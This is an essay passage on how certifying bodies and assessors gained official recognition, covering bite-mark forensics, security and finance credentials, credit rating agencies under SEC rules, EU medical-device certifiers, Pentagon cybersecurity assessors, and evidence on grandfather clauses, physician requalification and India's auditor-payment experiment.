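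The committee also recommended mandatory certification for forensic practitioners. This is consistent with its criticism of bite-mark analysis only because it separately called for research into whether forensic methods were valid. If courts had adopted only the certification recommendation, they might have given more weight to the experts whose methods most needed testing.

Later experiments strengthened the criticism. Mary Bush and colleagues at the University at Buffalo used one set of teeth to make 23 bites in the skin of cadavers and found that no two marks had identical measurements. In 2015 Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty showed photographs of 100 injuries to 39 dentists certified by the odontology board. They first asked whether each photograph contained enough evidence to judge if the injury was a human bite, a question that comes before whose teeth made the mark. The dentists were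 unanimous in only four of the 100 cases.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, published a draft review of bite mark analysis in 2022 and a final version in 2023. The reviewers concluded that the evidence supported none of three assumptions: that people's front teeth have unique patterns, that skin records those patterns accurately, and that analysts can interpret them accurately. They also noted that practitioners may disagree about whether an injury is a bite mark.

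Some practitioners blamed the wrongful convictions on individual dentists who had overstated their findings or ignored the board's guidelines. That is plausible for some of the cases, but it does not explain why certified dentists with long experience disagreed so often about the same photographs. Others argued that recognising a bite is still useful because investigators can swab it for saliva and test the DNA, and because it may be evidence of child abuse. These arguments are better, but they support a narrower kind of work than naming the biter, and in the first case the identification comes from the DNA analysis.

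Over several years, the board itself revised its guidelines so that members could no longer identify one person as the biter. They could say only that they excluded a suspect, did not exclude the suspect, or could not decide. This change, forty years after the board was founded, reduced what a favourable opinion claims. But "not excluded" can still mislead a jury. If a mark is so vague that half the adults in a city could have made it, the dentist can truthfully say that the suspect is not excluded, though the jury learns almost nothing from this.

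### What lets a weak start recover

A generous exemption matters less as a profession grows, provided that the exemption has a firm deadline and later entrants face a real test. Even if all of the first 46 CISSP holders had been exempt, they would be a tiny fraction of the 165,000 people who held the certificate in 2024. The exempt share of CRISC holders has fallen much more slowly because the exempt group was so large. Extending the deadline, as ISACA did, is also risky. ISACA justified the extension by demand, but this was demand for a certificate without an examination, and a body could use the same argument to extend an exemption repeatedly.

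Growth alone doesn't improve the syllabus, so a body also needs a way to revise what it tests. CFA Institute commissioned its first survey of what investment professionals do in 1995 and has gathered such evidence continuously since 2007. It uses the results to choose the topics for its examinations, which now cover bonds, derivatives and much else that the first syllabus left out. The founders' choice of subjects was evidently not permanent, even though practising charterholders still write the questions and mark the essays.

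Outside accreditation can put pressure on the certifying body itself. In 2004 the CISSP became the first security certificate accredited to ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people. BCSP, the safety professionals' board, now has all its certificates accredited to the same standard. An accreditor can check whether an examination matches the job, whether candidates are treated fairly and whether holders must show that they have kept up their skills.

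None of these remedies would have been enough for bite-mark analysis, because examiners who share a mistaken belief with the candidates give the highest marks to those who have learned it best. A survey of forensic dentists in the 1980s would have found that they compared teeth with injuries, so an examination on that subject would have matched the job closely. An accreditor could have approved the examination, and members could have passed it again every few years.

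People could correct the board's method only when they could check its answers independently. DNA tests made this possible by showing who had left saliva or blood at a crime scene, and experiments did so because the researchers knew which teeth had made each mark. Outsiders also needed the standing to act on the results. In 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body that investigates forensic errors, recommended that courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until researchers had validated them. American courts more often followed earlier decisions to admit the evidence, many of them made before anyone had tested it properly.

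Computer security is easier to test this way. An examiner can plant flaws in a practice network and count how many a candidate finds. In 2015 ISACA, which now also offers a credential in AI auditing, introduced a security certificate whose candidates have to deal with realistic problems in a virtual laboratory. People with three years' experience and people with thirty can take the same test, and the examiner knows the right answers without having to trust any of them.

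## When governments recognised the first firms, 1975 to today

Certificates such as the CISSP gained acceptance one employer at a time. A government can make private assessors' opinions matter much faster by writing a rule that relies on them, but it must then decide which assessors to recognise. American securities regulators accepted the leading credit raters as they were. European authorities required every medical-device certifier to qualify again. The US Defense Department needed assessors for a scheme so new that nobody had yet qualified.

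### Credit ratings in the capital rule

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A credit rating agency judges how likely the borrower is to repay it and gives the bond a grade, such as AAA or BBB. John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroads. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from holding bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. White argues in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* that the regulators had in effect let a few private publishers decide which bonds were safe.

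The SEC did something similar for brokers in 1975. A securities firm must hold enough capital to protect its customers if it fails. When it calculates that capital, it deducts a percentage of each bond's market value, known as a haircut, in case the price falls. The new rule allowed a smaller haircut on bonds that a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO, had graded as safe. Suppose the haircut is 5 per cent for a well-rated bond and 15 per cent for a poorly rated one. A firm with $10 million of bonds then deducts $500,000 if they are well rated and $1.5 million if they are poorly rated, so it has a reason to prefer highly rated bonds whatever it thinks of the ratings.

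*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives, shows that confidence in the rating agencies had little to do with their place in the rule. The SEC wanted to protect investors after a wave of broker failures, and its first draft, in late 1972, did not mention ratings. Of the 151 letters it then received, 13 discussed the rating agencies and nine recommended making their ratings compulsory. Firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, which already had such a rule for its own members, were the first to suggest this.

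Some SEC staff preferred to rely on market prices, and they had reason to distrust ratings. SEC investigators had just reported on the Penn Central railway, whose short-term debt kept a top rating until three weeks before it went bankrupt in 1970, although people at the rating firm knew of its troubles. In September 1973 Lee Pickard, the official who handled most of the letters, said that staff were "still not certain" about using ratings, but two months later the SEC included them in its draft.

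The final rule did not name the agencies that qualified or give any criteria. A Chicago broker had asked the SEC to name them and suggested Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. SEC staff later named the three in no-action letters, in which they promise not to recommend action against someone who behaves in a stated way. The SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) cites a letter of 24 November 1975, whereas the archival history dates the first naming to a letter to Lehman Brothers in March 1976. Both letters went to brokers who wanted to know which ratings they could use. The three agencies gained official status without taking any test or publishing a record of their accuracy.

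White thinks the SEC feared that a bogus agency might sell AAA grades to anyone who paid. The worry was sensible, and accepting three established agencies was a quick way to address it. But the SEC could have done this without leaving the entry rules unwritten for the next three decades.

### How issuers came to pay

For most of the industry's history, investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. The agencies switched to charging bond issuers between 1968 and 1970, according to the archival history, or in the early 1970s, according to White. White notes that nobody has definitively established why. Photocopiers may have let investors share the manuals without paying, or the Penn Central collapse may have made issuers more willing to pay to reassure investors. Issuers may also have been willing to pay because the bank rules had made a good rating valuable to them.

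The money let the agencies grow. Moody's never had more than four staff between 1920 and 1935, but by 1995 it employed 560 analysts and S&P employed 800.

Moody's had been selling ratings for about sixty years before it began charging issuers, so the founders of credit rating did not set the issuer-pays rule. But the arrangement was only a few years old when the SEC wrote ratings into federal securities law, and officials already understood the conflict of interest. The SEC built on the payment arrangement that happened to exist, as Congress had done with auditors in 1933.

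### A test that favoured incumbents

SEC staff later developed criteria for new applicants. The most important was whether the main users of ratings already recognised the agency nationally as credible. For newcomers, this requirement was circular. Investors who had to use NRSRO ratings had little reason to look at other agencies' ratings, so issuers had little reason to buy them, and an agency without customers could not become nationally recognised.

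SEC staff recognised only six more agencies between 1982 and 2005. The first four all merged with one another or with Fitch, so by the end of 2000 the original three were again the only recognised agencies. Staff then recognised DBRS, a Canadian agency, in 2003 and A.M. Best, which specialises in insurers, in 2005. The SEC addressed its letter about DBRS to Pickard and Djinis, the law firm that Pickard had joined after leaving government.

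In 1997 the SEC proposed to write the criteria into the rule, including national recognition. The Department of Justice objected the next year that this would create "a nearly insurmountable barrier to entry" and suggested giving newcomers provisional status for their first 12 to 18 months. The SEC adopted neither its own proposal nor the department's suggestion.

Provisional status would have broken the circle, but 18 months is too short to learn whether a rater is any good. If one safe-looking bond in 500 defaults each year, a newcomer that rates 200 of them will see a default about once every two and a half years, which is too rarely to judge it by. Regulators would have had to rely on other evidence, such as the agency's staff and methods, or its grades for riskier bonds, which default more often.

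### Reform before and after the crash

Enron's collapse drew attention to the raters as well as the auditors, because the raters had graded its debt as safe. Critics also thought the staff letters were opaque, and in 2006 Congress responded by replacing them with formal registration (the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007)).

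An agency applying for registration now needs written statements from at least ten large institutional investors who have used its ratings for three years. The U.S. Code's *15 USC 78o7* exempts from this requirement any agency that had been the subject of an SEC staff letter before 2 August 2006. This grandfather clause was mild, because the incumbents still had to register and disclose their methods, conflicts of interest and past performance, and the largest could easily have found ten satisfied investors. The three-year condition was harder on newcomers, who had to find customers without the status that helps attract them.

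The same law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so its examiners can check whether an agency followed its own method but cannot require a better one. The PCAOB, by contrast, writes the standards that auditors follow. Rating agencies may not present their registration as government approval.

The SEC registered its first rating agencies in September 2007, after the mortgage crisis had begun. They had given top grades to bonds backed by risky home loans, based on assumptions about house prices that proved far too optimistic. The federal commission that investigated the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

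The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to set up an office for credit ratings and examine every registered rating agency each year. Two other parts of the act tested how far the government could do without the established agencies.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign a rating agency to each new asset-backed bond, a bond repaid from a pool of loans. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings, but they could no longer have picked the agency most likely to be lenient. In the final act, Congress asked only for a study and left the decision to the SEC. SEC staff completed the study in December 2012, according to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, but the SEC has not created the board.

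The other concerned liability. The act made it easier to sue agencies if issuers quoted their ratings in certain offering documents, so the big three refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for many asset-backed bonds, so new public issues stalled. SEC staff quickly agreed not to enforce that requirement. Because only a few agencies could do the work, they could defeat a rule by withholding that work.

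Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove ratings from their own rules. The SEC took them out of the brokers' capital rule at the end of 2013, 38 years after putting them in. The big three's share of the market did not drop sharply afterwards, which suggests that the rule was not the main thing keeping newcomers out. They held 98.8 per cent of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15 per cent at the end of 2023 (SEC, 2025). Much of this small decline came before the capital rule changed, as their share was already down to 96 per cent in the SEC's 2012 report, which Inside Mortgage Finance covered in *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market*.

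The total hides large differences between markets, because government bonds make up more than three-quarters of all ratings.

| Type of rating, end of 2023 | Share held by the big three |
|---|---|
| Government securities | 98.9% |
| Financial institutions | 88.7% |
| Corporate issuers | 86.4% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% |
| Insurance companies | 58.6% |
| All ratings | 94.2% |

Excluding government securities, the big three's share is about 79 per cent. They took 91.9 per cent of the industry's revenue in 2023, down from 94.1 per cent in 2020. Newcomers have done best with complex bonds. Kroll, which entered the business after the crash, rated 63 per cent by value of the commercial mortgage bonds issued in 2023 without federal backing. Several agencies usually rate each bond, so the agencies' shares of this market add up to more than 100 per cent.

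One reason the old agencies persist, according to SEC staff, is that many pension funds and investment managers have guidelines that name the three agencies, and some bond indices accept only bonds rated by particular agencies. Investors may keep these terms because they trust the agencies' long records or don't want to renegotiate thousands of contracts. State insurance regulators also still use ratings to set insurers' capital requirements. The government's choice had spread into arrangements that the SEC could not repeal. Agencies still mainly charge the issuers whose bonds they rate.

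The entry barrier is sometimes reasonable. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones, a small agency, had the resources to rate government and asset-backed bonds again after an earlier ban (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026)). The SEC declined the application on 12 August, and Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to resolve the concerns. According to the SEC's figures for 2023, the firm had 20 analysts for about 14,200 ratings, or 710 each. S&P had about 645 ratings per analyst, but 85 per cent of those were for government securities, where one analysis can cover many bonds from the same issuer.

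### Making Europe's device certifiers qualify again

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a pacemaker or breast implant needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has designated. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. A certificate issued in one country allows the device to be sold throughout the EU, so under the rules of the 1990s, one lenient national authority could expose patients in every member state to unsafe devices.

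The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland. TÜV's staff visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the implants or the business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

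In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's accounts, but had to act once there was evidence that a device might not comply. England's Court of Appeal had set almost the same limit on auditors' duties in the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896. Despite the EU ruling, French appeal courts later found the certifier TÜV negligent.

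Other certifiers were also too easy to satisfy. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a manufacturer and a hip implant with the known faults of a recalled model, and found certifiers willing to approve it. From 2013 the EU required unannounced visits and sent teams from several countries to inspect the certifiers. The number of these certifiers, known as notified bodies, fell from about 80 in 2012 to just under 60 in 2017, as some gave up the work or lost their designation.

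The EU then went much further than the SEC had. A regulation adopted in 2017 set every existing designation to end on the day the new rules took effect and required each body, however experienced, to apply again. Joint teams of national and EU experts examined the applicants' staff, procedures and independence, a process that often took well over a year.

| Date | Notified bodies for medical devices |
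|---|---|
| 2012, old rules | About 80 |
| 2017, old rules | Just under 60 |
| January 2019, new rules | 1 |
| May 2021, when the new rules took effect | 20 |
| Late 2022 | About 35 |
| 2025 | About 50 |

Some of the bodies disappeared for reasons other than a failed inspection. Lloyd's Register, for example, withdrew from the work in 2019 without seeking a new designation, and British bodies lost their status when the United Kingdom left the single market.

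The EU soon had too few certifiers for the work. It had already postponed the new rules by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under them and received 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and certifiers expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then.

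In March 2023 the EU let most older medical devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 if their makers applied for new certificates in time. This gave the devices a temporary grandfather clause, which the EU had refused to the certifiers that approved them. So a patient could receive an implant in 2026 that had passed only the old, weaker review.

Some products disappeared anyway. Children's heart specialists reported difficulty getting certain catheters for newborns. These catheters sell in such small numbers that a new certificate may cost more than they earn. The shortage of certifiers was only part of the cause, since the regulation also required more clinical evidence from manufacturers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules.

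It is harder to say whether the certifiers got better. In a 2016 *BMJ* study, Thomas Hwang and colleagues found that 27 per cent of new devices approved first in the EU later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of those approved first in the United States. This difference supports the case for reform, although devices launched first in Europe may have been riskier to begin with. No comparable study isolates the effect of redesignation. Inspectors did make certifiers correct faults in their procedures, but nobody has shown how many injuries this prevented.

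Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, which creates a conflict of interest. The shortage of certifiers may have temporarily weakened it, because a certifier with a queue of clients can afford to lose one who wants an easy review.

### Assessors for the Pentagon's suppliers

Since the end of 2017, the US Defense Department had expected contractors that handle sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements, but it mostly relied on their own word that they did. In January 2020 it published the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, under which it planned to have outsiders assess all of its suppliers, some 300,000 companies. Many firms could test computer security, but none had qualified to assess companies against this model.

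That month a group of volunteers, largely from industry, founded a non-profit company called the CMMC Accreditation Body. Under an agreement in March and a contract in November, the department gave it the sole right to approve assessors. The department paid the body nothing, so it depended on fees from the people and firms it approved.

Some of its directors worked for companies that could sell training or advice to the same contractors. In September 2020 the body advertised sponsorship packages for up to $500,000. Critics called this "pay to play" because a sponsor might later seek approval as an assessor. The body withdrew the offer, and the board removed its chairman and another director.

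The founders had a partial defence. They were unpaid, they knew a subject that few officials had time to learn, and the department had asked them to build a national scheme without a budget. These circumstances explain why they needed money, but they do not justify raising it from firms the founders would judge. The department could have avoided the problem by paying the start-up costs itself, which would have been small compared with what it was asking contractors to spend.

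The first individual assessors raised the usual problem of who was qualified to examine them. In the summer of 2020 the body chose several dozen experienced applicants, gave them a short course and called them provisional assessors. The full examinations opened only in 2022 and 2023. The department was stricter with assessment firms. Its own cybersecurity examiners inspected each firm's networks before the firm could assess anyone else, and the first firm passed in 2021. Government staff thus had the same role as New York's regents in 1896, but unlike the regents, they knew the subject.

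In late 2021 the department reduced the number of assessments it needed. It let companies with less sensitive information assess themselves, and an official at each company has to vouch for the result. Its final rule for the scheme, which took effect in December 2024, set firmer terms for everyone involved:

- The accreditation body must meet the international standard for accreditors, ISO/IEC 17011, and have a policy on conflicts of interest. A separate organisation trains and certifies the assessors.
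- An assessor needs a full certificate, three years' experience in cybersecurity and one year in audit or assessment, and must renew the certificate every three years. Provisional status no longer suffices.
- Nobody may assess a contractor whom they helped to prepare in the previous three years.
- Assessment firms must pass the government's inspection again every three years and gain accreditation under another international standard, ISO/IEC 17020, within 27 months of starting work.

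The founders' generation therefore did have to requalify, about four years after it began. Contractors still choose and pay the firm that assesses them. In January 2025 the department's inspector general reported that officials lacked adequate checks on whether newly authorised firms had met every requirement.

The department estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment every three years, or some 25,500 a year. If the roughly 80 firms authorised in late 2025 shared that work equally, each would have to complete about 320 assessments a year, more than one every working day. The department has spread the requirement over several years of new contracts, partly to allow time for the number of assessors to grow.

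### Testing again without running short

A regulator cannot easily retest assessors when there are very few of them. S&P alone accounts for half of all outstanding ratings, so the SEC could not suspend it without disrupting the bond market, and S&P's managers know this. The EU could threaten its certifiers more credibly because it had dozens, although it still ran short of them. The Defense Department had the easiest task because it announced, before any contract depended on the first assessors, that their status was provisional. They had little ground to complain when that status ended, and few companies would have suffered if some had failed.

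In an established profession, much depends on whether existing practitioners may work while they wait to be examined. Suppose 60 certifiers can each review 100 devices a year, and manufacturers submit 5,000 a year. Inspectors can examine 12 certifiers a year, and 15 of the 60 would fail. The table shows what happens over the five years it takes to examine them all.

| Arrangement | Reviews left undone | Reviews by certifiers that would fail |
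|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops work until they pass | 13,750 | None |
| Everyone works until examined, in random order | About 400 | Up to 3,750 |
| Everyone works until examined, the weakest first | About 2,000 | Up to 940 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why stopping everyone at once does so much harm. Letting certifiers work until their turn comes removes nearly all of the shortage, but it allows several thousand reviews that patients should not rely on. Examining the weakest certifiers first cuts those reviews by three-quarters, if complaints and past errors are a good guide to who is weakest. The shortage then grows because the bad certifiers leave sooner and only 45 remain for work that needs 50. Five competent newcomers would close that gap, so a regulator that plans to retest incumbents should start admitting new certifiers a few years before it does so.

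## What has been measured about exemptions and about who pays

Most claims about founders' rules, including the case for retesting Europe's device certifiers, rest on little measurement. But economists have estimated what exempt workers earn, and medical researchers have compared doctors who had to requalify with slightly older ones who did not have to. In India, a team of economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of more than 200 factories.

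### What exempt workers earn

In a draft paper, *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering*, Han and Kleiner (2018) used census and survey records from 1940 to 2015 to study 13 occupations that every American state now licenses, including doctors, accountants, barbers and teachers. States licensed the same occupation in different years, so they could check whether wages rose more in states that had passed a law than in states that had not. The comparison works only if wages in both groups would have followed the same trend without the laws. Wages did follow the same trend before the laws, but working hours did not, so the results for hours are less reliable.

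Han and Kleiner inferred who had used a grandfather clause from how long each person had probably been in the occupation, because the census does not record it. If an occupational therapist had ten years' experience and her state had passed its licensing law five years earlier, they counted her as exempt. By this method, about 3 per cent of workers were exempt. The method can misclassify people who change careers, since a 45-year-old who became a therapist last year may appear to have decades of experience.

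Exempt workers earned 4 to 6 per cent more than comparable unlicensed workers, or $2,400 to $3,600 a year on a wage of $60,000. Their hours did not change significantly. Licensing raised pay by 4 to 9 per cent across the 13 occupations, so exempt workers did not clearly gain more than other licensed workers. Their advantage was getting the higher pay without having to do the new training.

Comparing exempt workers with newcomers gives a closer estimate of what the exemption itself is worth. In states with recent laws, newcomers earned 8.2 per cent more than exempt workers, but their better education and other measured differences would have predicted a gap of 10.8 per cent. Han and Kleiner treat the 2.6-point difference as a possible benefit of being exempt. Some of it could instead come from things the census does not record, such as loyal clients.

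Pay also rose by about 2 per cent for every ten years a licensing law had been in force. That fits Leland's prediction that a profession left to itself will set its standard too high. Standards have risen after licensing in some professions. The requirement for accountants went from four years of university to five in the 1990s, and the requirement for physical therapists went from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate. But pay did not follow the same pattern everywhere, since licensing was associated with much higher pay for doctors and lower pay for teachers and architects.

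The effect on the number of people in an occupation was inconclusive. Han and Kleiner (2016) reported that hours rose as a law aged, but in the 2018 draft they fell slightly. The economists also found no link between the number of exempt workers in a state and the passage of its law. This counts against the idea that veterans get such laws passed because there are many of them, though in New York a handful of organisers was enough to pass one.

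Redbird (2017), in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, reached a different conclusion from a wider sample of more than 4.5 million workers in 500 occupations over 30 years. After a state introduced a licence, the typical weekly wage fell by between 0.19 and 1.23 per cent and had not risen twenty years later. The number of workers grew by more than 7 per cent, and the shares of women and black workers rose a little. Redbird's explanation is that unlicensed occupations have barriers too. A beginner without contacts may struggle to get a first job, whereas a licence comes with published steps and schools that teach them.

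*A Response to "New Closed Shop"* (Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons, 2018) objected that this sample contained only a few people per occupation in each state and year. That makes each small group's figure unreliable, but it need not bias an average over so many workers. The paper's other objections are stronger. The wage data left out the self-employed, who include many dentists and doctors, and the analysis combined occupations that are very hard to enter with others that require almost nothing. Redbird also counted everyone covered by a licensing law as licensed, although most engineers, for example, can work without a licence. The census data that Kleiner and Han used have the same problem, as their draft acknowledges.

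*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023), a later paper, supports Kleiner's side. It studied occupations that some states license and others do not, and found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. It estimated that licensing reduced the total value that workers and consumers got from the occupation by 12 per cent.

The employment results conflict, but the wage results may both be right for different kinds of licence. Much of the recent growth in licensing has been in blue-collar work, where a licence may demand too little to keep many people out, whereas medicine demands years of training. If so, what founders require of newcomers affects pay more than whether the law requires a licence. None of this evidence covers quality of work, such as whether an exempt accountant overlooks more frauds than one who passed the examination.

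### The emergency doctors who missed the deadline

In emergency medicine, a group of doctors sued over income they said they had lost by missing an exemption. The American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM) held its first examination in 1980, when few hospitals offered a residency, the supervised training that normally leads to a medical specialty. Doctors could therefore also qualify for the examination through a practice route, which required 7,000 hours of emergency work over at least five years. Everyone took the same examination, so the exemption covered only the training.

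ABEM closed the practice route in 1988, eight years after the first examination. After that, even a doctor with twenty years in emergency rooms could not sit the examination without training as a resident. Gregory Daniel, a doctor from the Buffalo area, sued in 1990, and many others in the same position joined him. They accused ABEM, 28 hospitals and an association of residency directors of colluding to restrain trade and monopolise the market for certified emergency doctors, according to the federal appeals court that heard the case (Second Circuit, 2005).

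The case failed on standing, the question of who may sue. Under American antitrust law, a plaintiff's loss must come from the harm that a restriction does to competition. The judge in the Western District of New York noted in *Daniel v. American Bd. of Emergency Medicine* (2003) that the doctors wanted the higher income they would have earned with a certificate. They were asking, in effect, to share in the benefits of the restriction. The appeals court agreed in *Daniel v. American Board of Emergency Medicine* (2005) that they lacked standing, and also ruled that they had sued ABEM and the hospitals in the wrong place. Judge Katzmann accepted the rulings on place but thought the doctors did have standing.

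So after fifteen years, no court had decided whether ABEM had a good reason to close the route. Residency may well have produced better emergency doctors, in which case the board was right to require it once enough places existed. But the court's reasoning makes such rules hard to challenge. Excluded practitioners have the strongest motive to sue, but their complaint is about lost income. Patients and insurers may pay higher prices, but each loses little and may never learn the cause. Professional bodies are still subject to antitrust law, and the Justice Department has cited the case as an example of courts applying it to them, in a document about another medical board.

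### Doctors certified for life

That other board, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), certifies internists, who specialise in the care of adults. It used to certify them for life. When it introduced voluntary requalification, fewer than 10 per cent of eligible doctors took it up (Peri and Eisenberg, 2025, *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*). Even leaders of the field seldom requalified (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013, *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*). From 1990 ABIM therefore issued certificates that lasted ten years. Most doctors certified before then keep their certification for as long as they hold a valid medical licence (ABIM, 2022).

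Doctors certified in 1989 and 1991 had trained at nearly the same time and passed similar examinations, but because of the cut-off, only the later group had to requalify, in 2001. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014), a study in the medical journal JAMA, compares outcomes for the two groups' elderly patients before and after that year. The main measure was hospital admissions for conditions that good outpatient care can often control.

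| | Certified 1989, exempt | Certified 1991, had to requalify |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 974 | 956 |
| Patients | 69,830 | 84,215 |
| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, 1999–2000 | 37.0 | 37.9 |
| The same, 2002–2005 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| Yearly cost of care per patient, 1999–2000 | $5,133 | $5,157 |
| The same, 2002–2005 | $7,793 | $7,633 |

Admissions rose steeply in both groups, probably because the patients were getting older. After adjustment for other differences, the increases differed by only 0.1 admissions per 1,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. The requirement is therefore unlikely to have prevented more than about one such admission in 35. It could still have improved care in ways that rarely affect admissions. *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), an interview about the research,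 makes the same reservation.

Costs grew by $167 less per patient in the group that had to requalify. With 88 patients per doctor in the sample, that is a saving of about $14,700 per doctor each year. Doctors would probably spend much less on requalifying. *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, an article by critics of the scheme, cites an estimate of $23,607 over ten years for a general internist, including time, under the more demanding rules of 2014. Doctors would bear that cost, but most of the saving would go to the government's insurance scheme for the elderly. It is also unclear whether the doctors in the sample saved money by ordering fewer useless tests or fewer useful ones.

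In a smaller study in the same issue of JAMA, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues examined 105 internists at four hospitals for military veterans. Thirty-four had lifetime certificates. The study found no significant difference between the two groups on any of ten measures of care, such as how many patients with diabetes had their blood pressure under control. Some of these results are imprecise because so few of the doctors were exempt. For one heart-failure treatment, the odds that a patient received it could have been anywhere from 39 per cent lower to 60 per cent higher with a doctor who had a time-limited certificate. All the exempt doctors had also qualified before 1990, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rule from those of age and experience.

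Later research looks more favourable to requalification but answers a different question. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status*, which ABIM funded, follows 1,260 internists certified in 1991. Twenty years later, 474 of them had let their certificates lapse. Those who had kept theirs did slightly better on five of six measures, such as how often they gave patients with diabetes the recommended blood tests. The differences ranged from 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Similarly, among nearly 48,000 internists certified between 1990 and 2003, those who did not pass the requalification examination within ten years were about twice as likely to be disciplined by a state medical board.

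In both cases, though, the doctors partly chose which group they were in. A doctor who is careless or close to retirement may be less likely to requalify and also less likely to order a routine test. The 1989 and 1991 groups differed only in a date that nobody chose with the new rule's effects on patients in mind, so comparing them gives better evidence about the rule.

In 2022 ABIM began offering an alternative to the ten-yearly examination, in which doctors answer up to 30 questions every three months and may consult books. ABIM (2025) announced that, among more than 4,000 hospital doctors, those who scored in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer patient deaths per 1,000 admissions in the first week than those in the bottom quarter. *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, a doctor's attack in Sensible Medicine on the research, points out that three of its authors worked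 for ABIM, that the doctors were volunteers and that the deaths came before the test.

The timing means that taking the test cannot have saved those patients, but this matters less if the aim is only to learn whether higher-scoring doctors give better care. Doctors in the second and third quarters did almost exactly as well as those in the top quarter, with 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths than the bottom quarter. If the result holds up, the test helps find weak doctors but does little to rank the rest. That would favour testing exempt members too, since nobody can find the weak doctors among them without a test.

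Peri and Eisenberg describe a review of 33 studies of requalification, of which 16 found better results, 14 found no difference and three found worse results. They add that no tangible evidence shows that exempt doctors give worse care. Many doctors who must requalify resent the cost. ABIM's fee for general internists rose from $795 in 2000 to $1,940 in 2014, and nearly 23,000 doctors signed a petition against that year's changes. Other doctors sued under antitrust law, but the appeals court held that they had not plausibly alleged that ABIM forced them to buy requalification, according to MLex's *American Board of Internal Medicine gets dismissal of antitrust claims affirmed*.

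ABIM tells the public which doctors have used the exemption, whereas New York's 1896 title did not show which accountants had. ABIM may list a doctor with a lifetime certificate as "Certified, Not Participating in MOC" (maintenance of certification). KevinMD's *The controversy over maintenance of certification for grandfathered physicians* (2026), an opinion piece, calls the label misleading and potentially harmful to those doctors' reputations. The label is accurate, but the evidence does not establish that it is a sign of worse care.

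All these exempt internists had passed ABIM's first examination, so the research covers only exemption from requalifying. Its findings can't be applied to people like the first accountants, many of whom had never passed any test.

### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The western Indian state of Gujarat has required polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. As in financial audits, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution control board. A factory could not keep the same auditor for more than three years in a row. This was a stricter rotation rule than the one American audit firms successfully resisted.

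Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested another arrangement in 2009 and 2010, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the board and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, picked at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
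- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineers returned to repeat one in five of the auditors' measurements, without telling the auditors in advance which ones.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, but few of the independent readings did.

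Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board could cut off a plant's water and electricity or close it.

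Some auditors worked for plants in both groups in the same year. They reported more truthfully on the plants they had been assigned but kept filing false readings for the plants that paid them. They evidently knew how to take a measurement, so a harder entry examination would probably not have stopped the false reports. This gives founders deciding what to settle first a reason to pay at least as much attention to who pays as to who may enter.

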